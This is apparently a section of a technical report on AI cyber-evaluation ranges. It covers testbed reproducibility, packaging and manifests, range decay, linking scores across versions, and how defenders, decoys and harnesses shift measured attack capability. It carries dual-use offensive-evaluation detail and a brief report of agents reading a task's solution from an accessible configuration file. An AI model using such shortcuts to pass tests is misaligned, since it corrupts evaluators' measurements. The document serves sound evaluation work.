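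The formula also assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve, or that there are enough runs for their average to approximately follow one. Maricq and colleagues found that the CloudLab measurements did not follow a bell curve, and that methods without this assumption gave significantly different answers. One such method sorts the run times and uses their ranks. The true median has a 93.75% chance of lying between the fastest and slowest of five runs, and a 96.9% chance with six, so six is the minimum for a 95% interval. With 20 runs, the sixth and fifteenth fastest times are the ends of an approximately 96% interval. The CloudLab team published its data and built a tool that recommends experiment settings from past measurements.

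As with builds, more repetitions on one server don't help if that server is unusual. Suppose a password takes 55 minutes to crack on most of an evaluator's servers but 10% longer, or 60.5 minutes, on one of them. An agent with an hour left will succeed on the normal servers and fail on the slow one every time. If one AI model gets the slow server more often than the others, it will look worse than it is. Evaluators can time the scripted solver at least six times on each physical server, record which server hosted each run, and rotate the models among the servers.

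Rented servers need the same checks, and the customer can't see what else is running on the hardware. *Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?* (Uta, Custura and colleagues, 2019) surveyed papers from top systems conferences and found that researchers regularly ignored variability when they ran experiments in the cloud.

### SPHERE, DETERLab's successor

In October 2023, the US National Science Foundation began funding SPHERE, a four-year project to build research infrastructure. Mirkovic, Kocoloski and Balenson (2024), in *Enabling Reproducibility through the SPHERE Research Infrastructure*, report that DETERLab's users had moved to SPHERE by the end of 2024 and that DETERLab had shut down. Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues (2025), in *SPHERE*, list 48 general-purpose machines inherited from DETERLab and 144 new ones. The team added graphics processors, smart-home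 devices and industrial controllers during 2025, and the last type of hardware, programmable network nodes, was due in March 2026. SPHERE was still in beta in March 2026, when its users were around 130 researchers and between 200 and 1,000 students a semester.

Much of SPHERE's design responds to DETERLab's problems with reuse. Users can start by typing commands by hand and move to scripted notebooks once the experiment is stable. SPHERE plans to record the manual commands to help turn them into a script. It also works with the committees that check the software and data behind conference papers, so that an experiment can stay on the testbed after the committee has reproduced it. Researchers can get summer funding to adapt their work into standard environments for others to use, which matters because cleaning up an old experiment mostly benefits other people.

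It is too early to tell how much reuse will follow. USC Information Sciences Institute's *SPHERE* (2026) lists current and planned standard environments, including a censorship lab, the internal network of a heavy-duty vehicle and collections of software from security papers. It doesn't name a company network of the kind AI evaluators need. The user publications on the institute's *Outreach* page cover subjects such as traffic routing and denial-of-service attacks, and none of the titles suggests a test of AI attackers. The research testbed and cyber range communities have at least started discussing how they could work together, and SPHERE staff attended an October 2026 seminar on the subject at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

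### What changes when the subject is an AI agent

Testbed users lost track of what they had typed, but an agent's harness can save every command automatically, with less effort than any of the testbeds required. An evaluator can also apply SPHERE's idea of turning manual commands into scripts by cleaning up the log of a successful agent run and keeping it as a new scripted solver.

The number of runs in testbed experiments is a poor guide for AI evaluations. White and colleagues describe a file system study that tested all 420 combinations of settings on 20 machines in 30 hours, at 4.3 minutes per test. One test per combination can reveal a lot if the software behaves almost the same way each time. An evaluator who wanted 40 agent runs per combination would need 16,800 runs, which would take 50 days even if an agent could finish in 4.3 minutes. AI evaluators therefore have to choose a few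 important variations of a range. CloudLab's rank method still works for the solver's timings, but an agent's successes and failures need the binomial intervals described earlier.

Some of the testbeds' conveniences would be dangerous in a range. Emulab connected every local machine to the user's home directory on a central file server. This saved people from copying files, but reloading the machines' disks didn't reset the directory, so in a range it would leak state from one run to the next. It would also be a strong hint that the network was a test.

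Testbeds could rely on trust as well as technical barriers. Emulab's staff approved each project's leader, who then answered for the other members. An AI agent can't take on that responsibility. SPHERE's normal policy lets experiments reach the internet through web connections and SSH remote logins. This suits researchers who need to download software, but it looks too permissive for an AI attacker, given that AISI's agents used open internet access to act against real organisations. SPHERE's design also includes full containment for its riskiest experiments, and an evaluator could combine this with a harness that stays outside the testbed, as Inspect does.

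## Packaging a range so that another organisation can rerun it

Users of Emulab and DETERLab could repeat each other's experiments on the same testbed, though they seldom did. AI evaluators mostly run ranges on their own servers, so a second organisation needs either a copy of the range or access to the original. It also needs the agent's setup and the scoring code, because these affect the result.

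### What the package should contain

A team rerunning a range has to guess any detail that the original team leaves out. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the upkeep of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests. Its maintainers check new implementations against the original results and investigate deviations of more than 5%. Deviations of this size are fairly common because authors often don't publish details such as the model's sampling temperature.

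| Item | Details that are easy to leave out |
|---|---|
| Topology | Firewall rules and routes between subnets |
| Machine images or build recipes | A hash of every disk, or the exact version of every package |
| Physical server | Processor type, hypervisor version, and kernel version if the range has containers |
| Network rules | The outside sites that the attack machine can reach |
| Seeds and starting time | One seed per simulated employee, and the date on the machines' clocks |
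| Agent | Harness version, prompts, tools, limits, and every setting that controls the model's randomness |
| Scoring code | The rule for void runs |
| Scripted solver | The expected score, and the output and duration of each step |
| Known faults | Services that sometimes fail, and unintended shortcuts that agents have found |

### Inspect Cyber's two files

According to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, the institute released the package because teams kept writing their own setup code, which made evaluations hard to share. The package uses two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the infrastructure. The evaluation file contains the prompt, the flag and the name of the infrastructure file, so a team can move a test from Docker to Kubernetes without changing the prompt. AISI's *Project Structure* suggests keeping the Docker and Kubernetes infrastructure files in one folder, near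 the image recipes and the solution script.

An evaluation can have several variants, including one that supplies a script for checking that the test is solvable. AISI gives the example of a change in Kali Linux, a common system for attack machines, that made many evaluations impossible to solve. A team that ran only agents, without the script, could have blamed the models for the failures.

AISI also advises developers to keep privileged knowledge out of these scripts. If the accountancy firm's solver already contains the shared administrator password, it will succeed even when the file where an agent should find that password is missing.

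The agent must not have access to the solver. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a task from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, in a configuration file that the agents could open.

Packaging a range as two files doesn't guarantee identical builds, because an infrastructure file that requests the latest Kali image may give each team a different version. The example in METR's *Running evaluations* avoids this problem for the test code by specifying an exact saved version, but it names the model without a date.

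Other formats have similar parts. Dreadnode's *Manifest reference* requires a version number and a pass/fail rule, and CTFd's *Challenge structure* includes a folder for a written solution. Neither CTFd's layout nor AISI's has a separate file for seeds or known faults, which matter more in a range than in a single challenge.

### CAGE, an open toolchain for whole ranges

Liu and colleagues released AgentCyberRange with its toolchain, CAGE. The code is on GitHub, and the full dataset is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

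CAGE has an adapter for each harness, which converts the prompt and step limit into that harness's commands. A second team can add its own agent by writing an adapter and preparing an image, without changing the ranges. A proxy between the agent and the model service records every exchange in one format, so teams using different harnesses can compare transcripts.

The paper also lists the prompts, the harness versions and the server's kernel and Docker versions. The kernel version is particularly useful because all the ranges run in containers. Using containers probably also made the open release easier, since the team had no Windows machines to license. The main gap is that these lists can't fix the versions of extra tools that agents download during a run.

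### An illustrative manifest

A manifest is a short file that lists the contents of a package. This one is for the 20-host accountancy firm, and its format and figures are invented:

```yaml
range: accountancy-firm
version: 1.2.0
topology: topology.yaml          # 20 hosts, 3 subnets, firewall rules
images: images.sha256            # one hash per disk
server: {hypervisor: hypervisor.txt, memory_gb: 80}
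network: {internet: none, packages: local-mirror.sha256}
start: {clock: "2026-10-05T08:00Z", seeds: seeds.txt}
agent:
  harness: harness.sha256
  model: open-weights.sha256
  sampling: {temperature: 1.0, top_p: 0.95, top_k: 64}
  prompt: prompt.txt
  tools: attack-machine.sha256
  limits: {hours: 24, tokens: 100000000}
scoring: {code: score.py, void_rule: void.md}
solver: {script: solve.sh, score: 1.0, minutes: [35, 50]}
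reference: {runs: 40, average_milestones: 7.1, out_of: 12}
known_faults: faults.md
```

The last three entries let the second team check its copy.

### Images, recipes or hosted access

| | Disk images | Build recipe | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Same files on different servers | Close if the recipe fixes every version | Same range on the same servers |
| Size | Often hundreds of gigabytes | Small, plus the installers | Nothing to transfer |
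| Windows licensing | Sender usually needs Microsoft's permission to pass on the disks | Each team uses its own licensed copy | Provider needs licences that cover outside users |
| Safety | Receiver must contain the agent, and a leak exposes the whole range | Same, and a leaked recipe is easier to read | Provider handles containment but can read the visiting agent's commands |
| Upkeep | Certificates and trial licences expire | Downloads disappear or change | Provider does the work but can withdraw access |

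The accountancy firm's 630 GB of full disks would take 14 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Sending one Windows base disk and each machine's differences from it would be much quicker. Memory snapshots are less portable than disks because they may not resume on a different type of processor. The sender can replace them with a script that logs the simulated employees on.

Free trial copies of Windows make sharing easier, but the Windows Server trial lasts 180 days and the Windows 11 Enterprise trial lasts 90. After that, Windows shuts down every hour, which would ruin a day-long run. A recipe avoids sending Windows at all, but it should include the installer's hash, because Microsoft updates its downloads.

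Some companies sell hosted access to ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises fully managed ranges with known routes to completion and several copies running at once. Hosted access solves most of the practical problems, but it is the weakest check on a result, because a fault in the provider's servers would affect both the original test and the rerun.

A sensible compromise for a mixed network is to send images of the Linux machines and a recipe for the Windows ones. None of the three methods tests replicability, which would require the second team to build its own network from the written specification.

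### Openness and test secrecy

Anyone can look for mistakes in a public range. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* asks people who find a fault to upload logs that demonstrate it. But a published solver gives the full route through the range, and AI developers may collect it along with other web text. A model trained on it could follow that route without being able to find one in an unfamiliar network.

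Developers can't always publish the scoring code and keep the answers secret. CAGE scores its web application tests by comparing the address of each flaw an agent reports with a reference answer, so anyone who runs the full scorer needs those answers. Some of the flaws had no public exploit when Liu and colleagues wrote the paper, but that advantage may not last now that the dataset is public.

Private ranges avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check them. If a model completes a private range once in ten attempts, outsiders can't tell whether the other nine failed because of the model or an unreliable server. Abbas and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to give outsiders access to private tests without risking a leak, and call for a central, trusted protocol and a shared database of results.

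Until such a protocol exists, a few institutes can exchange full packages under a written agreement. The sender can put a unique random string in every file. If a later model can complete the string, the package has probably leaked into its training data. The sender can also publish a hash of the package before testing, to prove later that it didn't alter the range after seeing the scores. However, a small group of similar institutes may all overlook the same mistakes.

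Another compromise is to publish one variant of the range and hold back others with different passwords, file locations and planted attack paths. Outsiders can then check the scoring code and most of the network. If a model does much better on the public variant, it may have learned the answer, or the private variants may be harder. Testing both kinds of variant with a model trained before the release would help separate these explanations.

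### What joint tests have shown so far

In 2025, an international network of government AI institutes ran its third joint exercise. For the cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on Cybench, using CAISI's code, and on 79 easier tasks called Intercode. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams first ran both benchmarks with the same settings, including a temperature of 0.7 and ten attempts per task. Each team then varied different settings.

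This design makes it hard to measure how much the institution mattered. If one team's servers were less reliable, the effect could look like the result of whichever setting that team had changed. The main statistical model included the AI model, temperature, prompt, tools and token limit, but not the institution.

The exercise was more informative about faults. On one Intercode task, both models failed all ten attempts because the agent couldn't look up the address of a website hosting a file it needed, although the researchers could open the file in an ordinary browser. In another task, the prompt referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A scripted solver would have caught the first fault but probably not the second, because it doesn't read the prompt.

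A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 13% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of the other's. These figures are rough because the search included words like "Timeout", which can also appear when an agent runs a slow command. Seah and colleagues thought the affected tasks were still solvable but that the faults may have lowered the scores.

Small differences in the agent's setup also mattered. When the researchers removed the Python tool from the harness, success rates fell only slightly, but token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. A second team that forgot to include this tool might get similar scores at first and then run out of budget. The two models also had different amounts of randomness at the same temperature, because only one had extra settings that excluded unlikely words.

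The detailed analysis shows that higher temperatures hurt Model E, but the summary attributes this effect to Model F, probably because someone swapped the labels. Including the raw results in the package would let a second team catch such mistakes.

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a public set of 41 exploit-writing tasks and AISI's private range, The Last Ones. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models. The exact 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is about 0% to 45%, so the average step is more informative.

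The institutes published one joint set of figures, so the assessment shows that they can share a test, but not how closely results from two independently run copies would match. The way Kimi K3 was hosted also limited which tests they could run, and AISI planned to run its usual tests once the model's weights were public. Outsiders would have trouble repeating the comparison even with a copy of the range, because the institutes tested the closed US models with their safeguards switched off.

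### An acceptance procedure for the receiving team

Before the receiving team starts, the two teams should agree on how much their results may differ. The receiving team can then work through these steps:

1. Compare the files with their hashes, and check that the attack machine can reach only what the network rules allow.
2. Run the solver on 30 fresh builds. Every run must get the full score within the expected time. A second script that skips a necessary step must fail.
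3. Run a reference agent 40 times, each on its own build, and compare the results with the sender's.
4. If any step fails, find and fix the cause, then start again from step 1. Record the fault in the package.

The solver runs need few resources, but the reference agent checks more, because it reads the prompt and tries other routes. It should use a model with public weights, so that both teams can run the same one. It should also succeed only some of the time, since an agent that always fails can't show that one copy is harder than the other.

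The 5% tolerance used by Inspect Evals is too strict for a range if it means five percentage points. Suppose two teams each run the same agent 40 times on identical copies of a range, and the agent's true success rate is 50%. Their measured rates would differ by more than five points over half the time. Each team would need about 770 runs to keep the difference within five points 95% of the time.

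Checking only for a statistically significant difference is too lenient. If the agent succeeds in six of ten runs on the sender's range and two of ten on the receiver's copy, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, although the receiver's copy could easily be faulty.

Comparing average progress takes fewer runs. Suppose the range has 12 milestones, the standard deviation between runs is three milestones, and the teams want to detect a difference of two. If each team does 40 runs, they can accept the copy if their averages differ by no more than 0.9 milestones. An identical copy would pass about 82% of the time, and one that was two milestones easier or harder only about 5% of the time.

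On the server described earlier, 40 day-long runs take about 15 days, so the receiving team should look at where the early runs stop instead of waiting for all 40. Suppose half of the sender's runs that reach the file server get past it. If ten of the receiver's runs reach it and none gets past, an identical copy would produce that result only about once in 1,000 times. The receiving team should then check the file server before starting more runs.

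## Keeping an ageing range working and equally difficult

A range that passes every acceptance check in January can fail in December even if nobody has changed its files. Deleted packages and lapsed licences can stop it from working, and newly published attacks on its software can make it easier to break into.

### How a build recipe decays

A recipe for a Linux web server might start from a base image on a public registry, install a database from the distribution's package repository, download a web application from its developer's site, and add a certificate. Registries delete images, distributions move old releases off their main servers, and developers take down vulnerable versions. Certificates and trial copies of Windows expire on a fixed date.

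These faults are fairly easy to notice, because the build stops or a service refuses connections. An update that fixes the intended flaw is harder to notice, because everything else still works. If the recipe doesn't specify a version of the web application, a later rebuild may install one without the flaw that was the agent's only way in. The build finishes, the login page loads and the readiness check passes, but the agent can no longer get in. An evaluator who tests one model before the rebuild and another after it may conclude that the second model is worse.

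### How many old recipes still build

The best measurements of decay are for containers. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 container builds less than two years after they had succeeded on GitHub in 2023. Only 3,836 (72%) still worked. Missing base images explained 43 of the 1,462 failures (3%). *DockerMock* (2021) attributes 42 of 203 failures (21%) in an older collection to the same cause, so the share seems to vary a lot between samples.

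Many of the recipes that still worked produced a different image. Malka and colleagues compared 1,096 rebuilt images with the originals. In half of them, at least 22.6% of the packages differed, and only 70 had the same version of every package. The researchers didn't check which changes were security fixes, so their results don't show how often a rebuild removes a flaw.

Saved images can disappear too if they stay on someone else's registry. The team found the original location and digest of 3,620 images, but 2,079 of them were no longer accessible.

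Even two builds made with the same tools rarely match exactly. Solarin (2026) built 1,123 working recipes twice in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, and only 2.7% gave identical images. Standardising the timestamps raised this to about 21%. Logs, caches and unpinned versions caused many of the remaining differences. Evaluators who rebuild a range need to compare package versions and settings as well as hashes, because a hash may differ only because a log file has changed.

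These studies covered individual recipes, but a range needs all its machines at once. The technology firm in the earlier example has 18 Linux hosts. If each had its own recipe with an independent 72% chance of still building, the chance that all 18 would build would be 0.72¹⁸, or about 0.3%. At 88%, the study's rate for recipes for Docker's official images, it would be about 10%. The real chance is probably higher, since hosts often share packages and tend to fail together. Even so, a team that leaves its recipes alone for two years should expect to repair some of them.

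### Rebuilding a flaw from public reports

If the vulnerable package is no longer available, the team may have to recreate the flaw from public descriptions. Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, tried this with 368 memory flaws in Linux software. Five experienced analysts followed the reports and filled any gaps with standard settings, such as a Linux release from the year of the report. They reproduced 202 flaws (54.9%). Another 2,000 hours of debugging and guesswork raised the figure to 95.9%, and the whole project took 3,600 hours.

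Incomplete reports caused most of the difficulty, but age also contributed. Of 6,044 web links connected to the reports, 1,350 no longer worked. In one case, a newer XML library in the operating system stopped the vulnerable version of PHP from installing. Some flaws appeared only with a particular compiler option or a patch from one distribution, so a range's recipe should record these details as well as version numbers.

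AI agents can now reproduce many known software flaws cheaply. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reproduced 428 of 841 recent flaws at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw attempted. *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 60 of 110 at $0.73 each, but included only Linux flaws with public exploit code. The success rate depends heavily on which flaws are chosen. The system in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 82.9% of one collection and 54.3% of another.

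The services in a range are among the harder things to reproduce. Ullah and colleagues' system reproduced 73% of flaws in software libraries but only 45% in web applications. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found that agents consistently failed when a target needed several components and a login. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that public reports usually name the vulnerable version but not the services around it, which is likely one reason for the difficulty. Today's best models would probably do better, since Ullah and colleagues used o3 and o4-mini, and Nguyen and colleagues used an inexpensive DeepSeek model.

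Automated repairs can also remove a vulnerability without anyone noticing. During development, Ullah and colleagues saw agents install the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one, or build a simplified imitation of the software when the real installation failed.

### When a solver succeeds for the wrong reason

Regular solver runs can detect a silent fix only if the solver depends on the flaw. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, reran 102 packaged flaws that *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) had presented about a year earlier. In an initial sample, only three of ten cases listed as working still gave any sign of success when run unchanged. Three more recovered after small changes, such as pointing the package installer to Debian's archive.

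Chen then ran the exploits from 30 apparently successful cases on patched software, and 20 still appeared to work. One script was supposed to demonstrate a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but it crashed the library by passing it an empty value, which can crash any version. In two other cases, the base image already contained the fix, but the test still showed the expected signs of success. An evaluator who ran solvers like these every month would keep getting good results long after an update had removed the flaw.

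All 30 cases came from one collection made by an automated pipeline, so solvers written by hand may be more reliable. But every solver, whether handwritten or generated, should be checked to confirm that it succeeds on the range and fails on a copy whose only relevant difference is the fix. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) replays each exploit on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the software. Repeating the check is also worthwhile, because Nguyen and colleagues saw a few tests pass on one system and fail on another. *BeyondSWE* (2026) runs its tests five times and discards any task with unstable results.

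### Why a frozen range gets easier

Even if the team preserves every file, attackers keep learning about the software. More than 40,000 flaws entered the US national vulnerability database in 2025, according to Ullah and colleagues. Few will affect any particular range, but one may be enough to let an agent in.

This matters most for hardened ranges. The first agents tested on Zero Energy had to work out their own attacks, but an agent tested on the same frozen software in late 2027 may start with information about several of its flaws.

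Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a hardened range by discovering flaws itself. A year later, someone publishes an exploit for the range's file server, which gives the next model a separate route that works half the time. Even if the next model is no better at discovering flaws, the published exploit triples its chance of success to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

A frozen range can become easier as new exploits for its software are published, and retesting an older model may not reveal this. A model that first scored about 20% will still score about 20% if it was trained before the exploits came out and the agent has no internet access, so the range will look as hard as before. Evaluators can give the older model the new advisories and exploits and see whether its score rises. They can also count how many of the newer model's successes relied on flaws published after the team froze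 the range.

There is little evidence on how much published information helps. Ullah and colleagues took 15 flaws that their system reproduced reliably and tested it again with less information about them. The system reproduced 11 without the security advisories, which often include exploit code, and nine with only a short description. Because it could already reproduce all 15, the results could only get worse. Many of the failures without advisories also came from installing the software or checking the exploit, whereas a range provides working targets.

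The larger test gives conflicting results. For the 25 most common types of flaw, the success rate was 56% with public exploit code and 43% without it. But flaws without public exploit code made up about 49% of the whole sample and 54% of all successes, which suggests that the success rate was higher without the code. These figures can't be used to correct for a range's age.

Patching the range every month would close newly published vulnerabilities, but each update also changes the test slightly. An update may close the planted attack path, change a default setting or break another service. Selective patching is difficult on Windows because Microsoft bundles most monthly fixes into one cumulative update.

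Nguyen and colleagues describe a compromise for Linux that keeps one vulnerable component and updates everything around it. For example, their recipe for Heartbleed, a flaw that leaks a server's memory, puts an old version of OpenSSL on a recent Linux system. This reduces the number of unrelated known flaws, but few companies would have that combination of software. If a flaw depends closely on the surrounding software, the whole system has to come from the same period. Planted weaknesses such as reused passwords and excessive permissions usually age better, since software updates rarely remove them.

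A published solution also makes the range easier, and patching may not restore the difficulty if the attack route relies on passwords and permissions. The team has to change the route itself, which creates a new version of the test.

### Remedies and their limits

| Remedy | Helps with | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Digest for every container image | Base images that change | Fails if the registry deletes the image, and doesn't control packages that the recipe installs later |
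| Private package mirror | Packages that disappear or change | Needs storage, and an old mirror may lack the fix needed for the solver's control |
| Saved images | Changes to any file | Licences and certificates still expire, and known flaws accumulate |
| Regular solver runs with a patched control | Broken services and silent fixes | Tests only the solver's route |
| Version number | Mixing up scores from different tests | Doesn't show whether the new version is harder |
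| Older models run on each new version | Estimating the change in difficulty | Expensive, and providers withdraw old models |

Specifying package versions is worthwhile, but it doesn't keep those versions available. In Malka and colleagues' study, the recommended practices, including specifying versions, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether recipes still built. A build can even fail because a repository has deleted the specified version, but that is better than a build that silently installs a patched one.

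The version number should change whenever an update could affect an agent's chances of success, including updates to the attack machine. Abbas and colleagues found that repeating manual tests after each update created substantial extra work, so releasing a new version once or twice a year is more practical than patching every month. The team can still rebuild the range monthly as a check, because the cause of a failure is easier to find when little has changed since the last successful build.

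### Linking scores between versions

Suppose an older model succeeds in 16 of 40 runs (40%) on version 1 of a range and 12 of 40 (30%) on version 2. A new model is tested only on version 2 and succeeds in 16 of 40 runs, the same rate as the older model on version 1.

The two 40% scores come from different tests, so they don't show that the models are equally good. On version 2, the new model leads 40% to 30%. If the runs are independent, an approximate 95% interval for that lead goes from −11 to 31 percentage points, so the new model could be much better or slightly worse.

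The older model's drop from 40% to 30% is just as uncertain, and version 2 may not be harder. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point drop needs about 356 runs on each version. At Zero Energy's $429 a run, the runs on both versions would cost over $300,000.

The simplest estimate of the new model's score on version 1 adds back the 10 points, which gives 50%. This calculation uses three uncertain scores, so its approximate 95% interval is 24% to 76%. It also assumes that the difference between versions is the same number of points for both models. Other assumptions give different answers:

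| Assumption about version 1 | If the new model scores 40% on version 2 | If it scores 80% on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate is 10 points higher | 50% | 90% |
| Success rate is 1.33 times as high | 53% | 107% |
| Odds of success are 1.56 times as high | 51% | 86% |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The older model's odds were 0.67 on version 1 and 0.43 on version 2, so their ratio is 1.56. Using odds avoids impossible results like 107% and matches the hierarchical model described earlier. The three methods give nearly the same result when the new model is about as strong as the older one, but a weak model's results are a poor basis for estimating how a much stronger one would have done.

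All three methods also assume that the changes affected both models similarly. Suppose the older model did better on version 1 because of a web server flaw that version 2 fixed. A new model that never used that flaw might score 40% on both versions. Or version 1 might contain flaws published after the older model's training, and a new model that knows about them could score 90% there. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened, though the transcripts may help.

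With only these three scores, the evaluator can report that the new model did somewhat better on version 2, but cannot conclude that it is better or that version 2 is harder. Any estimate for version 1 should appear with its interval and assumptions. A graph of progress over time should show a break between the versions.

If version 1 still works, running the new model on it is better than estimating the model's score there. Otherwise, the evaluator should link the two versions using several older models of different strengths, preferably with public weights so that no provider can withdraw them. The link is more believable if these models' odds of success all change by about the same factor between versions.

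Both versions should be tested in the same weeks with the same harness, which requires keeping a working copy of version 1 until the linking runs are finished. Keeping the same linking model also helps while its scores stay well away from 0% and 100%. With 40 runs per score, one link has a standard error of about 11 points. If the evaluator uses a different linking model for each of four successive updates, the standard error grows to about 21 points.

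## Judging whether a simplified network overstates or understates capability

Even a range that stays equally difficult for years may be easier or harder than the real networks it represents. It overstates an agent's capability if the agent succeeds more often there than it would against a real organisation of the same kind, and understates it if the agent succeeds less often. Most ranges probably do some of both, because some simplifications help the agent and others hinder it.

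### Arguments in both directions

A planted path makes an attack easier because it guarantees a way through, and an agent that suspects it is being tested may guess that there is one. If there are few irrelevant hosts, the agent doesn't waste hours on them. Without defenders, a noisy scan or a hundred wrong passwords has no consequences. Starting the agent with a foothold also spares it the work of breaking in.

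Other simplifications make an attack harder. Real networks collect unplanned weaknesses, such as forgotten test servers, while a range's designers often build only one attack route. A range without employees rules out phishing, or tricking people into revealing a password or running a program. One without cloud services has no stolen access keys or badly configured online storage to exploit. Real intruders can also take weeks, but most tests end within hours.

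A test range with one planted attack path can overstate or understate the threat an agent poses to a real network. Suppose an agent completes a certain kind of path in 20% of attempts, so it scores 20% on the range. A well-run company may have no path like it, in which case the agent would fail there every time and the score would overstate the threat. A neglected company may have five such paths, all independent and equally hard. If the agent has time to try them all, its chance of completing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the score would understate the threat.

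### AgentCyberRange with and without hints

AgentCyberRange has several features that simpler ranges leave out. Of its 156 hosts, 113 are decoys, and some of its eight ranges have antivirus software, an AI defender or honeypots (fake services set up to catch intruders). Four of the eight ranges require the agent to evade defences.

Liu and colleagues tested six models at three hint levels, with three attempts at each. Without hints, the agent received only the addresses of the entry points. The next level added a map of the internal network, and the most detailed level also listed specific flaws, leaked passwords and other weaknesses. The table gives the average share of targets that each model compromised.

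| Model | No hints | Map | Map and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

The map made almost no difference, and the small drops are probably chance, given how much results varied between attempts. The detailed hints helped every model. They cover both which hosts are worth attacking and how to attack them, so the improvement from them is a rough upper limit on how much the decoys reduced performance. For GPT-5.5, that limit is about 15 percentage points. Even with the detailed hints, GPT-5.5 failed on more than half of the targets in an average attempt, so finding the weak hosts was only part of the difficulty.

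The transcripts support this. Agents spent many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced human would have started with the most promising machines. They also had trouble linking one success to the next. On the planted path through a company wiki, agents took over the wiki's server but didn't search it systematically for passwords, so they never reached the code repository. PentestGPT-V2, a harness designed for this kind of work, failed at the same point.

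Some features of the test probably raised the scores. Even without hints, the prompt told agents that more hosts lay behind the entry points, warned them not to spend equal effort on decoys, and named tools for tunnelling further in. Agents also set off honeypots repeatedly, but the score counted only the hosts they took over, so these alarms had no effect on it unless a defender reacted.

The two-hour limit probably lowered the scores of slower models. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per attempt without hints, so many of its attempts must have ended at or near the limit.

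AgentCyberRange has no phishing, Windows domains or attacks on cloud accounts. The lack of Windows domains matters most for large companies. According to industry figures cited by Happe, over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 rely mainly on Active Directory to manage users. It isn't clear whether this omission raises or lowers the score, because a domain gives an intruder more ways to spread but also requires different skills.

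### The same networks with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closest to changing one feature at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked four networks, first with no defender and then against an AI defender, either another copy of Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. On the two simpler networks, attacks lasted up to an hour, and the table shows the results when defenders covered every host.

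| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hosts | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 hosts | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | 11 hosts in 4.2 hours | 6 hosts in 12.2 hours | 11 hosts in 4.8 hours |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 hosts in about 48 hours | 0 in 6.9 hours | 0 in 4.7 hours |

Defending a single host helped much less. On the 30-host network, the attacker still captured between 18 and 21 flags, depending on which host had the defender.

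The zeros on the 30-host network overstate what a real security team could do. The defenders blocked incoming traffic by default on every machine, which made all the servers unreachable. A company can't do that to a web server its customers use. A fairer test would keep checking that simulated employees and customers could still use the services they need, and would count a shutdown as a failure by the defenders.

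The healthcare and government result compares tests with different numbers of sessions. The undefended attacker took over 16 hosts in five sessions, while each defended test had only one. In its first session, which lasted just over four hours, the undefended attacker took over three hosts, so the fair comparison is between three hosts and none. Even that difference may not be due to the defence. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the company's firewalls and never noticed the attack, yet the attacker still took over no hosts. The paper credits protections that were already in place, such as strong passwords, but the undefended attacker had faced those too.

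In the technology company, the defender, Opus 4.6, changed all the domain passwords, but the monitoring system recorded the commands it used and still had its default password. The attacker logged in to that system and read an administrator's new password in the recorded commands, which gave it a way back in. A range with no defenders usually has no monitoring system either, so it leaves out both the protection defenders provide and mistakes like this one.

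The defenders also had administrator passwords for every host and, in the technology company and the healthcare and government tests, a 30-minute head start. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy. According to the paper, this probably made detection look too easy. The results are good evidence that leaving out defenders makes a range easier, but they don't reliably show how much easier.

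### From emulated networks to a live one

The choice of harness can matter more than any feature of the network. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts, which had known flaws and no defenders. In an ordinary harness, the model writes every command. The Incalmo harness instead lets the model choose broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another host, and conventional programs carry them out using a library of exploits.

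With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, Incalmo reached at least one important host or file in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best ordinary harness did so in three. Singer and colleagues examined some of the networks more closely and found that between 47% and 90% of the ordinary harness's commands were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. An evaluator who had tried only that harness would have greatly underestimated what Sonnet 4 could do.

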